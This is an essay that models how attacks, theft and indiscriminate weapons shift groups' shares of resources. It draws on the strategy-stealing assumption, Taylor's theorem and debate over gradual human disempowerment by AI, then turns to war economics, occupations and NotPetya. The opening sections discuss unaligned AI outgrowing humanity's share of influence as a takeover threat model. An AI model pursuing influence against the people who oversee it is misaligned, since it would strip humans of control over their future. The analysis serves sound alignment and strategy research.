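# Targeted and indiscriminate destruction: what each does to shares of influence

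## Shares of influence and the argument that competition preserves them

Influence is the ability to affect what happens in the future. People, firms, states and perhaps AI systems all have some, and a group's share is its fraction of the total. Destruction can be targeted or indiscriminate, and the two can affect shares differently. In a targeted attack, the damage falls on a chosen victim, as when one army shells another's factories or a thief empties an account. The attacker may or may not gain what the victim loses. When destruction is indiscriminate, as in an engineered pandemic, whoever causes it cannot confine the damage to chosen victims. If a pandemic destroyed the same fraction of everyone's resources, every group would be poorer but its share would stay the same.

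A well-known argument in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them, is framed almost entirely in terms of shares. It holds that a group that starts with most of the world's resources can keep most of them by copying whatever its rivals do. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans could lose their influence over key systems of society step by step as AI improves, without any sudden takeover. The argument about shares bears on the debate over this thesis, and in particular on whether each group keeps its influence if its AI serves it faithfully.

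### Why resources stand in for influence

Nobody can measure influence over the far future directly, so writers on the subject count resources. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales borrows the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's definition of power as, roughly, whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives. Examples include money and control of computing or energy generation. A power station is about as useful to someone who wants to build hospitals as to someone who wants to make paperclips, so an observer can count a group's holdings without first determining what the group wants.

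Resources are an imperfect proxy for influence. A faction that knows a parliament's obscure rules can get its way without owning anything, and it cannot sell that advantage or use it elsewhere. But resources account for many forms of influence, and they make shares simple to calculate. A group's share is its resources divided by the total resources of all groups.

Shares can change even when nobody loses anything. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, an unsigned essay, describes an investor with $100 who mistakenly gives $50 to a rival firm. The rival triples its money every year, while the investor only doubles his. After five years, the rival has $12,150 and the investor has $1,600. The investor has 32 times as much money as he had just after his mistake, but his share of the two fortunes has fallen from half to about 12%.

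### The strategy-stealing assumption

The argument responds to the worry that one group's resources will grow faster than another's. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) imagines a world in which humans control 99% of all resources and unaligned AI, AI with goals that people did not intend, controls the other 1%. People would hope that, in expectation, at least 99% of the universe's resources then go to things that humans like. But if the AI is better at turning resources into more resources, its share will grow beyond 1%.

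Christiano's answer is an assumption about what humans can copy. For any strategy that an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, he supposes, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. "Flexible" means that the humans can decide later what to do with it, which matters because they do not yet know what they want in the long run. "Stealing" means only copying. (Wei Dai, who argued with Christiano at length in the comments, noted that the name makes some readers think of literal theft.)

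The assumption is most plausible for making money. If an unaligned AI gets rich by trading, an aligned AI can trade in the same way and pay the proceeds to its owners. The assumption also holds when people gain by preferring to do business with others who share their values, because any group whose values are at least as common can do the same. A minority cannot copy a majority in this way, since it has fewer like-minded people to do business with.

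Christiano thinks the assumption is close enough to the truth to reason with, though he offers no clean proof and does not think it is strictly true. He lists eleven ways it could fail and worries most about alignment. If people could build very capable AIs but every one of them wanted paperclips, building one would help only people who wanted paperclips. He also lists the fragility of human bodies and the recklessness of actors who do not mind a ruined world.

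Christiano's last item is an advantage that doesn't depend on superior cunning. Suppose the AI has 1 unit of resources and humans have 99. If the AI invests everything in the long-run future while humans invest a tenth and consume the rest, the AI's 1 unit competes with 9.9, and it gets nearly 10% of the influence. Christiano regards this as a one-time loss that does not compound, and notes that a majority could recover some of it, for instance by taxing savers.

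One commenter on the post accepted the conclusion for a world where humans have solved alignment, hold 99% of resources and do not fight among themselves, but wondered how anyone would get there. The complaint is reasonable, because the failures that most people fear begin with unaligned AIs holding the larger share.

### Taylor's theorem

Christiano took the argument from Jessica Taylor, who had proved a version of it for an abstract game with n players. Each player picks an action from the same list. Each player's payoff depends on everyone's actions and on x, an unknown fact about the world that no player controls. No payoff is ever negative, and the game is unit-sum, meaning that the payoffs always add up to one, so each payoff is a share of the total.

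The game is symmetric if, whenever two players swap actions and everyone else keeps theirs, those two players also swap payoffs and nobody else's payoff changes.

A coalition is a set of players who choose together, and each player belongs to exactly one. A coalition's policy is a probability distribution over the joint actions of its members, so they can coordinate their actions even when they randomise.

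Taylor's Theorem 2 concerns a coalition with at least a fraction (k−1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number greater than one. That fraction is half for k = 2, two thirds for k = 3, and 99% for k = 100. Given the other coalitions' policies, such a coalition has a policy that earns it at least (k−1)/k of the payoff in expectation, whatever x turns out to be.

1. Treat everyone outside the large coalition as a single opponent with m members. The opponent has at most 1/k of the players, so the large coalition has at least k−1 times m.
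2. Cut the large coalition into k−1 blocks of m players each. Any players left over may do as they like.
3. Let each block draw its joint action from the probability distribution that the opponent uses, independently of the other blocks. The blocks copy the opponent's policy and roll their own dice.
4. There are now k teams of equal size with identical policies: the opponent and its k−1 imitators. Exchanging one team for another changes nothing, so by symmetry all of them have the same expected payoff. Call it E.
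5. The payoffs of the k teams and of the leftover players add up to one, and the leftover players cannot have less than nothing. Hence kE is at most 1, and E is at most 1/k.
6. The opponent therefore gets at most 1/k, and the large coalition gets the rest, which is at least (k−1)/k.

With Christiano's numbers, k is 100. Humanity splits into 99 groups, each with holdings equal to the AI's and each using the same strategy as the AI. Together, the groups expect at least 99% of the influence.

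The large coalition does not have to be well organised for this, because its members need to coordinate only inside their own block, on the same scale as the opponent. Taylor thought this important because a small group can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse, and a plan that relied on 99% of the world keeping a secret would be a poor one.

Small coalitions have no comparable guarantee. Taylor's Theorem 1 describes a symmetric game in which only the players who choose the most popular action receive a payoff. If a majority picks one action at random from a very long list and all its members play it, outsiders have almost no chance of guessing that action, and the majority receives nearly all of the payoff.

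A majority also cannot count on more than Theorem 2 guarantees. A coalition with 60% of the players has passed the threshold for k = 2 but not the one for k = 3, so the theorem guarantees it only half. A reply to Taylor showed that no better proof could raise this guarantee to 60%, and a game with five players is enough to see why. Each player chooses red or blue. Those who chose the more common colour pay 1 each, and those who chose the other colour split the money. Suppose two players team up and always choose one of each. The other three can do no better than two of one colour and one of the other, say two blues and a red. There are then three blues, who pay 1 each, and two reds, who collect 1.5 each, so the pair gains 0.5 and the trio loses 0.5. Adding 1 to each player's result and dividing by five converts the results into shares, and the trio, with 60% of the players, has exactly half.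 In the terms of the proof, the trio consists of one block that matches the pair and one leftover player, who gets nothing.

### Can people copy what a stronger rival does?

In the game, everyone picks from the same list of actions, but real actors' options for gaining resources depend on their circumstances. A fishing village cannot adopt an oil company's business plan. Taylor recognised that an "action" therefore has to mean something like a method for turning one's own circumstances into a plan, and she admitted that it is not obvious how to infer such a method from a rival's behaviour. Christiano's assumption fills this gap by supposing that an analogous strategy exists. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* gives two reasons why that might not help. People may not understand what the AI is doing, or they may understand it but lack the means to do it. For example, a human Go player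 can know that the program AlphaGo searches enormous numbers of moves and still be unable to search them.

Jan Kulveit, first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, makes a version of this objection in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* (2025). He supposes that every person gets an AI loyal to that person alone and, purely for illustration, that humans hold 60% of the world's agency, corporations 20% and states 20%. Corporations and states will presumably get loyal AIs too, and they can pay for more computation. At present a company relies on human brains, as its opponents do, so an individual can sometimes outwit it. Kulveit expects that a cheap personal model would usually lose to a corporation's most expensive one. Even if the corporation had many copies of the same cheap model, he argues, those copies could share information and act as one, while the AIs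 of millions of individuals would pursue different goals.

If Kulveit is right, the 60% cannot copy the 20%, and step 4 of the proof does not apply to the real world. But nobody has much evidence either way. Kulveit himself says the outcome is unclear without a theory of how differences in cognitive power affect bargaining, and his group had to cut its experiments on AI negotiation to almost nothing for lack of money. He still favours personal AIs as a marginal help, alongside something like a state aligned with empowering its citizens.

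One of his co-authors was similarly unsure in the comments on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, an essay about the paper. The co-author wrote that faithful AI representatives would not necessarily solve collective action problems, and that the crux is whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. The co-author gave the example of an arms race between neighbouring polities, which AI diplomats might end, or in which they might find more exotic ways to commit themselves to fighting. Another commenter thought that an AI which truly worked as an extension of its user, as a prosthetic leg does, would remove the problem. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) disputes the wider thesis with a mechanism-based critique of two gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and his colleagues.

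### What a unit-sum game leaves out

The argument has a different gap at step 5, which relies on payoffs that add up to one. Anyone can turn holdings into shares by dividing each holding by the total, but the shares don't show how large the total was. A rich world and the same world after a nuclear war can therefore have identical payoffs, and Taylor's theorem cannot distinguish between them.

Suppose the payoffs are amounts of resources instead of shares. They are still never negative, but their total now depends on what everybody does. The first four steps of the proof still hold, so the large coalition gets at least (k−1)/k of the expected total. However, this is the total that results when the coalition copies its opponent's policy k−1 times. Copying does no harm if the policy is to invest shrewdly. But if the policy is to release a pathogen and k = 100, a hundred pathogens are released,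 and the coalition gets at least 99% of the resources expected to remain.

Christiano argues that decisions made today hardly alter what is achievable in the very long run, so they mostly matter by changing the relative weights of different preferences "(or by causing extinction)". A catastrophe that killed half of every population and ruined half of every economy would do neither, since it would leave survivors and keep the relative weights the same.

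Wei Dai observed in the comments that people use the name "strategy-stealing assumption" both for the narrow claim that humans can capture a similar amount of influence and for the stronger claim that this would lead to an acceptable outcome. The stronger claim needs a further premise about what the influence is worth to those who have it.

A group's share, the total, and the value the group gets from its resources by its own standards are three separate quantities. Suppose a group holds 10 units in a world of 100, and one of two things happens to it.

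| | Group's resources | Total | Group's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| A rival seizes 6 units from the group | 4 | 100 | 4% |
| A catastrophe destroys 60% of everyone's resources | 4 | 40 | 10% |

The group ends with 4 units in both cases. After the seizure, it also faces a rival with 6 more units. After the catastrophe, its rivals have lost the same proportion as it has, so it still holds 10% of the total, now 4 units of 40 instead of 10 of 100. How much the loss matters depends on what the group wanted the resources for. If it wanted only to keep its rank among its rivals, the catastrophe takes away nothing it wanted. But if it needs 5 units to feed its members, some of them will starve even though its share is unchanged.

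## Attacks that take resources and attacks that only destroy them

In the seizure above, the rival spent nothing and kept everything it took. Real attackers pay for soldiers, weapons or skilled hackers, and they often destroy part of what they are trying to take, as when an army shells a city it wants to occupy. Once both losses are counted, an attack can leave the attacker poorer but with a larger share, and a group that took no part may gain the most.

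### When an attack raises the attacker's share

If total resources are 1, the attacker's resources equal its share, s. The attacker spends c on the attack and the victim loses L. The attacker receives gL, where g is the capture rate, and the remaining (1−g)L disappears. A thief who empties a bank account has a capture rate close to 1, and a bomber's is 0.

The attacker ends with s − c + gL. It is richer than before if gL is greater than c, or

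c/L < g.

The price of damage, c/L, is the amount the attacker spends for each unit the victim loses. An attacker that captures half of the victim's loss can spend up to 50 cents per dollar of damage without becoming poorer.

To find out what happens to its share, compare the attacker with everyone else combined. The others start with 1−s and lose L, which is a proportion L/(1−s) of what they had. The attacker's net loss is c − gL, a proportion (c − gL)/s of what it had. (If the attacker makes a profit, this number is negative.) The attacker's share rises if its proportional loss is the smaller of the two:

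(c − gL)/s < L/(1−s).

Rearranging this gives

c/L < [g + s(1−g)]/(1−s),

and the right-hand side simplifies to g + s/(1−s).

The highest price at which an attack raises the attacker's share is greater than the highest price at which it raises the attacker's wealth. The difference is s/(1−s), the attacker's resources divided by everyone else's. At prices between the two limits, the attacker ends up poorer but with a larger share. An attacker might accept this if it wants to win a war, where what counts is being stronger than the enemy, but it would be a bad result for an attacker that wants food.

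The width of this band depends only on the attacker's share of all resources. It is about 0.01 for an attacker with 1%, 0.25 for one with 20%, and 1 for one with half. An attacker that captures nothing can gain share only within this band. To do so, an attacker with 1% has to destroy more than 99 units for every unit it spends, while one with half has to destroy only more than it spends.

Suppose A, B and C hold 50, 30 and 20 units, and C attacks B. C uses up 2 units and B loses 10, so C uses 0.2 units for each unit B loses.

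| C's capture rate | C's resources | Total | C's share | B's share | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 20 | 100 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| 100% | 28 | 98 | 28.6% | 20.4% | 51.0% |
| 50% | 23 | 93 | 24.7% | 21.5% | 53.8% |
| 20% | 20 | 90 | 22.2% | 22.2% | 55.6% |
| 0% | 18 | 88 | 20.5% | 22.7% | 56.8% |

At a capture rate of 20%, C recovers exactly what it spent. Below that rate, C ends with fewer units than it started with, but its share still rises a little, even if it captures nothing. With no capture, spending just 2.5 units instead of 2 would have erased that gain, leaving C with 17.5 units out of 87.5, the 20% share it started with.

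### What bystanders gain

A does nothing and has 50 units in every row of the table. Yet when C destroys B's resources without capturing any, A's share rises by 6.8 percentage points and C's by less than half a point. C spent its own resources on the attack, but A received fifteen sixteenths of the share that B lost.

This happens because destruction shrinks the total, which raises the share of everyone whose holdings are intact, in proportion to what they already hold. If C had used up none of its own resources in the attack, its share would have grown by a ninth and so would A's, but a ninth of 50 is much more than a ninth of 20. Very small attackers therefore gain very little from destruction, however few resources it uses up. An attacker with 1% of the world's resources that destroyed half the world's resources, without using up or damaging any of its own, would end up with 2%. If it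 stole that half instead, it would have 51%.

Retaliation makes the difference larger. Suppose B copies C's attack, spending 2 to destroy 10 of C's units. A still has 50, B has 18 and C has 8. C's share is now 10.5%, about half its share before the feud, and A's is 65.8%. If both attacks had been thefts with full capture, B would have taken its 10 units back, and C would have ended with 18.8%. In the strategy-stealing argument, copying a rival's strategy is supposed to preserve shares. Here copying a theft nearly restores them, but copying a destructive attack increases A's share again and hurts C more than B, because C has fewer units.

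The number of bystanders matters too. Without A, C would start with 40% of the resources. Spending 2 to destroy 10 would raise its share to 47.4%, a gain of more than seven points instead of half a point.

### Counting an enemy's losses as gains

Military planners have long had a rule that a nation should weigh its own costs against those it imposes on the enemy. The economist Frederic Scherer remarked that he did not see the logic of this. Schelling (1967), in *The Strategy of Inflicting Costs*, began a defence of the rule and found that he did not fully understand its logic either.

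The rule works in a zero-sum contest, where one side's loss is the other's gain. The enemy cannot use fuel on one front that it has burned on another, so an operation that achieves nothing locally may be worthwhile if the enemy loses more than the attacker does. Schelling had been asked, as a supposed refutation, whether he would buy a hundred-dollar vest to stop a five-cent bullet. He replied that of course he would, if he valued his life. The sensible question is whether the enemy should buy the bullet, and it should, because spending five cents makes its target spend a hundred dollars.

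Comparing one side's costs with the other's requires a common unit, however, and Schelling warned that neither currency markets nor percentages of national income give the right exchange rate. For a group that cares only about its share, the calculation above does give one. A dollar lost by anyone else is worth s/(1−s) dollars to the group, where s is its share of all resources. If two equal powers hold all resources between them, each should count the other's losses at full value. A group with 20% of all resources should count a rival's dollar as 25 cents, and a group with 1% should count it as about a cent.

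Schelling thought it was thoughtless to offer war as an example of a zero-sum relationship. War kills people whose deaths benefit nobody, and the monarchs of 1914 destroyed most of a political system that had suited them. He also noted that war can weaken both sides relative to other countries, which is the bystander effect.

His further objection also applies to the share condition, since L measures the size of a loss but not its kind. Suppose an enemy wants fifty missiles to survive an attack. It can buy a hundred semi-hardened missiles at $1 each, half of which would survive, or fifty invulnerable ones at $2.20 each. It buys the semi-hardened ones for $100. Then its opponent develops a device that would destroy three quarters of them, so the enemy switches to fifty invulnerable missiles, which cost $110. Schelling's planner is delighted because the enemy, though it has lost only $10, now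 has half as many missiles with which to strike first.

But suppose the enemy could also have bought very soft missiles, a quarter of which would survive, at 53 cents each. It then buys two hundred of those for $106. It has lost $6 but has twice as many missiles for a first strike as it originally planned. Which of these outcomes occurs depends on a few cents in the price of a missile. Schelling concluded that outside zero-sum contests, one cannot tell from an enemy's costs how much one has gained, or even whether one has gained at all.

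The effect of an attack also depends on who bears the loss. If bombing causes a fuel shortage, a ruler who does not care about his subjects can let their houses go cold to keep his tanks moving. His country's share of world resources has fallen, but his army is as strong as before. An attack can also drain an army without hitting it. Schelling cites Burton Klein's finding that at the height of the Allied bombing of Germany, up to a third of German military production went into air defence.

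International relations scholars later debated similar questions about treaties and trade. Joseph Grieco held that states turn down profitable agreements when a partner would profit more, because a partner may become an enemy. He wrote a state's payoff as V − k(W − V), where V is its own gain, W is the partner's gain and k is how much the state minds the gap. The same formula can describe an attack, with W as the target's gain. If C spends 2 to destroy 10 of the target's resources, V is −2 and W is −10, so C's payoff is −2 + 8k, and C should attack if k is above 0.25.

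Robert Powell tried to explain where such a concern comes from. In his model, states want only absolute gains, but a rival's relative gain becomes dangerous if the rival can use it to win a war. When states would lose more by fighting than they could win, they can ignore the gap and cooperate. In his objection, Duncan Snidal showed that concern for relative gains is a serious obstacle to cooperation between two states but a much weaker one among many. C's attack shows why the number of states matters. It brings C 8 units closer to B but leaves C 2 units further behind A. Grieco's formula with a single partner includes only the first change.

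### Spite and the scale of competition

Biologists call behaviour spiteful if it reduces the reproduction of both the animal that does it and its victim. Natural selection acts on a gene's share of the population, so the arithmetic is similar to that for shares of influence. According to Hamilton's rule, a gene for a social act spreads if rb is greater than c, where c is the reproduction the actor loses, b is the reproduction the recipient gains, and r is their relatedness. Relatedness measures how much more alike the two are genetically than random members of the population. If the act harms the recipient by L, b equals −L, and the gene can spread only if r is negative.

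In a finite population of N animals, the relatedness r between two different animals is slightly negative on average. An animal's relatedness to the whole population, including itself, averages zero. Its relatedness to itself is 1, so its relatedness to the other N−1 animals must average −1/(N−1). With this value of r, Hamilton's rule implies that spite spreads if c/L is less than 1/(N−1). This is the same as the share condition for an attacker that captures nothing and holds 1/N of all resources.

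Andy Gardner and Stuart West argued that whether spite can evolve depends on the scale of competition. If a million animals all compete with each other, a spiteful act has to do nearly a million times more harm than the attacker suffers from it, so one might never expect to see it. If ten larvae are shut up in one fruit and compete only with each other for food, N is closer to ten than to the number of larvae in the forest, and a larva needs to do only about nine times as much harm as it suffers. Local competition makes it easier for spite to evolve for the same reason that C gains more from attacking B when A is absent.

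Calculating shares among people requires deciding whose resources to count in the total. Two neighbouring states that fight over a river may care only about their balance with each other, so an attack can be worthwhile to them even if they use a lot of resources to do the damage. The same war may reduce the attacker's share of the world's resources and increase the shares of countries outside the war.

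### Contests that destroy part of the prize

The calculation so far has treated c and L as fixed numbers, but in a fight both depend on what the other side does. Economists represent this with a contest success function, a formula that gives each side's chance of winning from what each side puts in. de Miguel-Arribas, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation*, use the standard version, named after the economist Gordon Tullock. If the two sides stake r₁ and r₂, the first side wins with probability

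r₁^γ / (r₁^γ + r₂^γ).

The exponent γ determines how much a larger stake helps. If one side stakes 20 and the other 10, the first wins two-thirds of the time when γ is 1 and four-fifths of the time when γ is 2. When γ is 0, each side wins half the time, whatever it stakes.

In the simulation, 10,000 players on a grid can cooperate, exploit cooperators, or fight, and the winner of a fight takes the loser's stake. When γ is 1, both sides break even on average. For example, a player who stakes 20 against 10 has a two-in-three chance of winning 10 and a one-in-three chance of losing 20. Fighting therefore only transfers resources, and new ones come from cooperation. Every player also loses a tenth of its resources each round, so a population without cooperators dwindles to nothing no matter who wins the fights.

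These contests only transfer resources, but it is easy to add destruction. Suppose that half of the loser's stake is destroyed and the winner takes the other half. The side that staked 20 now has a two-thirds chance of winning 5 and a one-third chance of losing 20, an average loss of 3.3. The side that staked 10 has a one-third chance of winning 10 and a two-thirds chance of losing 10, which is the same average loss. The loss is therefore proportionally heavier for whichever side is poorer, and any third party expects to gain share.

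Jack Hirshleifer, Herschel Grossman and Minseong Kim, and Michelle Garfinkel and Stergios Skaperdas built economic models of such contests. Each side divides its resources between production and arms, and fighting can destroy part of what the sides are fighting over. Suppose two equally strong rivals dispute 100 units, each has put 10 into arms, and a war would destroy 30. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning the remaining 70, which is worth 35 on average, or 25 after subtracting the 10 put into arms. If they split the 100 units peacefully, each gets 50, or 40 after subtracting arms.

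Garfinkel and Skaperdas explain why the rivals might still fight even if neither is mistaken about the other's strength. A war now may cripple the loser for years, which would let the winner spend less on arms and take more in later disputes. If the rivals care enough about the future, they may prefer a war that wastes 30 units to a settlement they would have to renegotiate, fully armed, every year. The attacker in the band between the two limits likewise gives up resources today for a stronger position.

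Kang and Unwin (2020), in *All-Pay Auctions as Models for Trade Wars and Military Annexation*, consider wars in which the winner takes only part of the loser's resources, as Russia did when it annexed Crimea. Each country secretly decides how much to spend on aggression, and neither gets that money back, so Kang and Unwin call the war an all-pay auction. In their payoff formula, the loser keeps a fraction α of its production and the winner gets the remaining 1−α. (At one point their text instead describes α as the fraction the winner acquires.) The winner's gain equals the loser's loss, so the capture rate is 1 even when the conquest is partial.

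Kang and Unwin also apply the model to trade wars, where the assumption of full capture fits less well. When two countries put tariffs on each other's goods, buyers may turn to suppliers in a third country. Kang and Unwin suggest adding a variable for what such third parties take. Unlike A, who only gained share, the third country also ends up richer because it sells more goods.

### What occupiers have captured

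Military occupations provide the best evidence of actual capture rates, because occupiers keep accounts. Liberman's *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) studied Germany's occupations in both world wars, the French and Belgian occupation of the Ruhr in 1923–24, Japan's empire and Soviet control of Eastern Europe. It found that ruthless occupiers could suppress resistance and make people collaborate. Many scholars at the time believed that nationalism had made it unprofitable to conquer a modern country, because workers would strike and partisans would blow up the railways. Alex Danchev's review of the book, *Vassals can be good for you* (Times Higher Education, 1996), reports Liberman's overall estimate that a surly vassal is worth about half as much economically as a committed ally.

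The largest of these transfers came from France. After its defeat in 1940, Germany charged France 400 million francs a day for the occupation, far more than the occupation cost. It also fixed an exchange rate that overvalued the mark by half or more, which made French goods cheap for German buyers. *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2006) puts the payments at 19.5% of French GDP in 1940, about 37% in each of the next two years and 55.5% in 1943. Over the whole occupation, they came to 111% of a prewar year's GDP, not counting what German troops seized. France raised roughly a third of the money by taxation, a third by borrowing and a third by printing it.

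Other countries also paid a great deal. Scherner and White report in *Paying for Hitler's War* that France and the Netherlands each delivered between a third and a half of their industrial output to Germany, while Denmark delivered about a tenth. Scherner and White attribute such differences to politics. Altogether, money from abroad covered between a quarter and a third of Germany's war costs.

These are extraction rates, which compare what the occupier received with what the victim produced. A capture rate compares what the occupier received with what the victim lost, including output the invasion prevented. Suppose a country's output falls from 100 to 80 under occupation and the occupier takes 40. The extraction rate is 40/80, or 50%. The country is left with 40 of its original 100 units, so it has lost 60, and the capture rate is 40/60, or two thirds.

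The French economy shrank during the occupation, which puts the capture rate below 1. Occhino and colleagues estimate that the payments alone required the French to consume 16% less for twenty years, and that forced labour in Germany and price controls added substantially to this burden. Some production also escaped the occupiers. In the Netherlands, clandestine output was 20–25% of agricultural production, according to work that Scherner and White cite. The Dutch therefore lost less than official statistics imply.

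Danchev mainly objects that Liberman defines profit too narrowly, leaving out the cost of winning the war and the cost of other states' responses. In the share condition, Liberman measures gL, less the expense of policing the territory, and sets aside most of c. Liberman himself says that Germany's conquests brought together a coalition stronger than Germany and its conquests combined. His figures are good evidence that g can be high, but they don't show that a conquest as a whole will be profitable.

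Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, questions whether g would be as high elsewhere. Liberman could study only countries that had been conquered, and Brooks points out that a population unwilling to fight an invasion may also be unwilling to resist an occupation. France fell in six weeks and then cooperated. Britain, which held out, might have been much less profitable to occupy. This is a good reason not to apply the French figures to every industrial country, though they still hold for France.

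The Soviet empire is the only one of Liberman's cases that falls mainly after 1945, and Brooks thinks it is the weakest. The Soviet Union took a great deal from East Germany just after the war but little from its other new satellites, and later it subsidised them. In 1988, a report that put the subsidy at $17 billion a year shocked the Soviet premier. A RAND study estimated that the empire as a whole cost up to 3% of Soviet national product in 1980, with nearly two thirds of the money going to Eastern Europe. On these figures, the capture rate had become negative because the Soviet Union was paying its satellites. Liberman replies that the satellites spent more on their armies than they received in subsidies, and that those armies added to Soviet strength. Brooks doubts that Polish, Czechoslovak or Hungarian troops would have been much use to Moscow in a war, and his doubt seems reasonable.

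Brooks also expects capture rates to fall as economies come to depend more on what people know than on what they own. An occupier can ship a steelworks home by rail, but a machine that only its trained operators understand is worth less when it arrives. Skilled people are also the most likely to leave before the borders close. Those who stay may have trouble financing new ideas, because investors know that an occupier could confiscate the proceeds. Liberman had argued the opposite, that computers and cameras make a population easier to watch and that people who do not grow their own food must work for whoever controls it. Brooks largely accepts that an occupier could keep such a population quiet, but he thinks the economy would be worth less even if nobody resisted. His case rests on deduction, because no modern knowledge economy has been through a long occupation that could test it.

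### Theft without occupation

Digital theft avoids most of these difficulties. In February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, and the FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. The thieves did not have to hold any territory or persuade anyone to go to work. The coins kept their value when they changed hands, so the capture rate was essentially 1 at the moment of the theft.

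The thief's gain falls once he tries to spend the money, because exchanges may freeze stolen coins and launderers charge a fee. The fee goes to the launderer, so it does not shrink the total, whereas C's bombing of B did. Bystanders who have no part in the laundering gain nothing from the fee.

Stealing information can favour the attacker even more. A spy who copies a chemical formula leaves the owner with the original, so the owner loses only what they earned by keeping it secret. If the spy's employer can make more from the formula than the owner loses, g is greater than 1, and the total grows.

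## Why some weapons and technologies cannot be aimed

When C attacked B in the earlier example, all ten units of damage fell on B. Few weapons are that precise. Gas drifts, viruses spread from host to host, and soot from burning cities could dim the sunlight over farms on another continent. Targeting is therefore a matter of degree, and a simple measure is the fraction of the damage that falls only on the chosen victim.

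Call this fraction t, and let D be the total damage when all resources add up to 1. Suppose the rest of the damage spreads over every group in proportion to its resources, so that each group loses a fraction (1−t)D of what it has. An attacker with share s that spends c and captures nothing gains share if its proportional loss is smaller than everyone else's:

c/s + (1−t)D < tD/(1−s) + (1−t)D.

The damage that spreads evenly appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

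c/D < t × s/(1−s).

The limit is the same as before when aim is perfect (t = 1), but an attack with no aim (t = 0) cannot raise the attacker's share if it uses any of the attacker's resources. C had 20% of all resources and used 2 units to destroy 10, so it could gain share only if t was above 0.8. If half of the damage had spread evenly, C's share would have fallen to 19.3% (17 of the remaining 88 units).

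### What lets damage spread

An artillery shell does its damage with the explosive inside it, so whoever fires it decides roughly how much harm it can do. A virus or a self-spreading computer program copies itself using what it finds at the target. Its user picks the first victim, but each victim then helps spread it to others the user cannot choose.

Damage also spreads through things that all groups share, such as the air, the oceans or a computer network. At Loos in September 1915, the wind blew British chlorine back into British trenches, where it injured more than 2,000 men. Chlorine thins out within a few kilometres, but particles in the stratosphere stay up for a year or more and travel around the world. A country that sprayed sulphur there to cool itself would therefore change other countries' climates too. Countries also share orbits. When Russia blew up one of its own satellites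 in November 2021, the crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, had to shelter from the debris.

Even a perfectly accurate strike can hurt everyone if everyone needs what it destroys. A missile that hit one of Taiwan's most advanced chip factories would wreck only a few buildings, but manufacturers in the attacker's own country would soon run short of chips, as would manufacturers elsewhere.

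It also matters whether anyone can recall the weapon. WannaCry, a program that locked hundreds of thousands of computers in May 2017, largely stopped spreading after a British researcher registered a web address that the program checked before it ran. Nobody can send such a signal to an influenza virus. Nobody can recall a landmine either, but it stays where soldiers buried it, so for decades it endangers only the people in that place.

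The table lists five cases from easiest to hardest to aim. NotPetya was a destructive program that spread through company networks in 2017. Mirror bacteria are hypothetical microbes whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary life.

| | Does it copy itself? | What carries it? | Does everyone depend on what it destroys? | Can anyone stop it after release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb on a barracks | No | Nothing | No | No, but the damage is over at once |
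| Anthrax | Inside a victim, but rarely from one person to another | Air, for tens of kilometres | No | Treatment and cleaning can limit it |
| NotPetya | Yes | Computer networks | Partly, since it stopped ports and drug production | Owners can disconnect and rebuild their machines |
| Pandemic influenza | Yes | People and the air between them | Yes, because every economy needs healthy workers | Only slowly, through immunity and vaccines |
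| Mirror bacteria | Yes, perhaps outside hosts too | Animals, travellers, water | Yes, because they might attack crops and ecosystems | Probably not |

### NotPetya

On 27 June 2017, malware called NotPetya began disabling computers at organisations across Ukraine. It displayed a ransom demand, but victims who paid could not get their files back. The attackers had broken into the company behind M.E.Doc, an accounting program that most Ukrainian businesses used to file their taxes, and sent NotPetya to its customers as an update. This aimed the attack at Ukraine, because few people had reason to install M.E.Doc unless they paid tax there. But once NotPetya was inside a network, it copied itself from machine to machine without further instructions, and it spread through the networks of multinational companies to computers outside Ukraine.

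In Ukraine, the NotPetya malware hit banks, hospitals, power companies, airports and most of the government, and workers at Chernobyl had to monitor radiation by hand. It also reached the Danish shipping company Maersk, which had the Ukrainian accounting software M.E.Doc on a computer in Odesa. Maersk had to reinstall 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers, and lorries queued outside its terminals in several countries.

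In a 2018 *Wired* article, Andy Greenberg reported a White House estimate of $10 billion in total damage. He also listed the losses of six foreign companies, which add up to about $2.3 billion: $870 million at the drug maker Merck, $400 million at FedEx, $384 million at Saint-Gobain, about $300 million at Maersk, $188 million at Mondelēz and $129 million at Reckitt Benckiser. If the White House figure is right, firms from outside Ukraine bore at least 23% of the damage, so t was at most 0.77. But the estimate is rough, and Ukraine's own losses are poorly documented.

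In February 2018, Britain, the United States and several of their allies blamed the Russian military for the NotPetya attack, and in 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers. Russia denies responsibility. Russian companies were among the victims, including the steelmaker Evraz and the oil company Rosneft, which said that its oil production continued. Home Credit's Russian bank had to suspend business with customers. Security companies gave different accounts of how badly Russia was affected. ESET, a Slovak company, found about three quarters of the infections it detected in Ukraine and less than 1% in Russia. Kaspersky, a Russian company with many Russian customers, named Russia and Ukraine as the two most affected countries.

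Some security researchers doubt that the spread was a mistake. Craig Williams of Cisco saw the attack as a warning to anyone who did business in Ukraine. If he was right, Maersk and Merck were intended targets, though it is hard to see why Rosneft would have been.

Poor aim also matters less when an attack is cheap. Russia produces about 2% of the world's output. Even if only half of the $10 billion in damage had fallen where the attackers wanted it, Russia could have spent about $100 million before losing share under the condition above, and NotPetya almost certainly cost much less. But the gain in its share of world resources would have been too small to notice, so the attack makes sense only as a way of hurting Ukraine.

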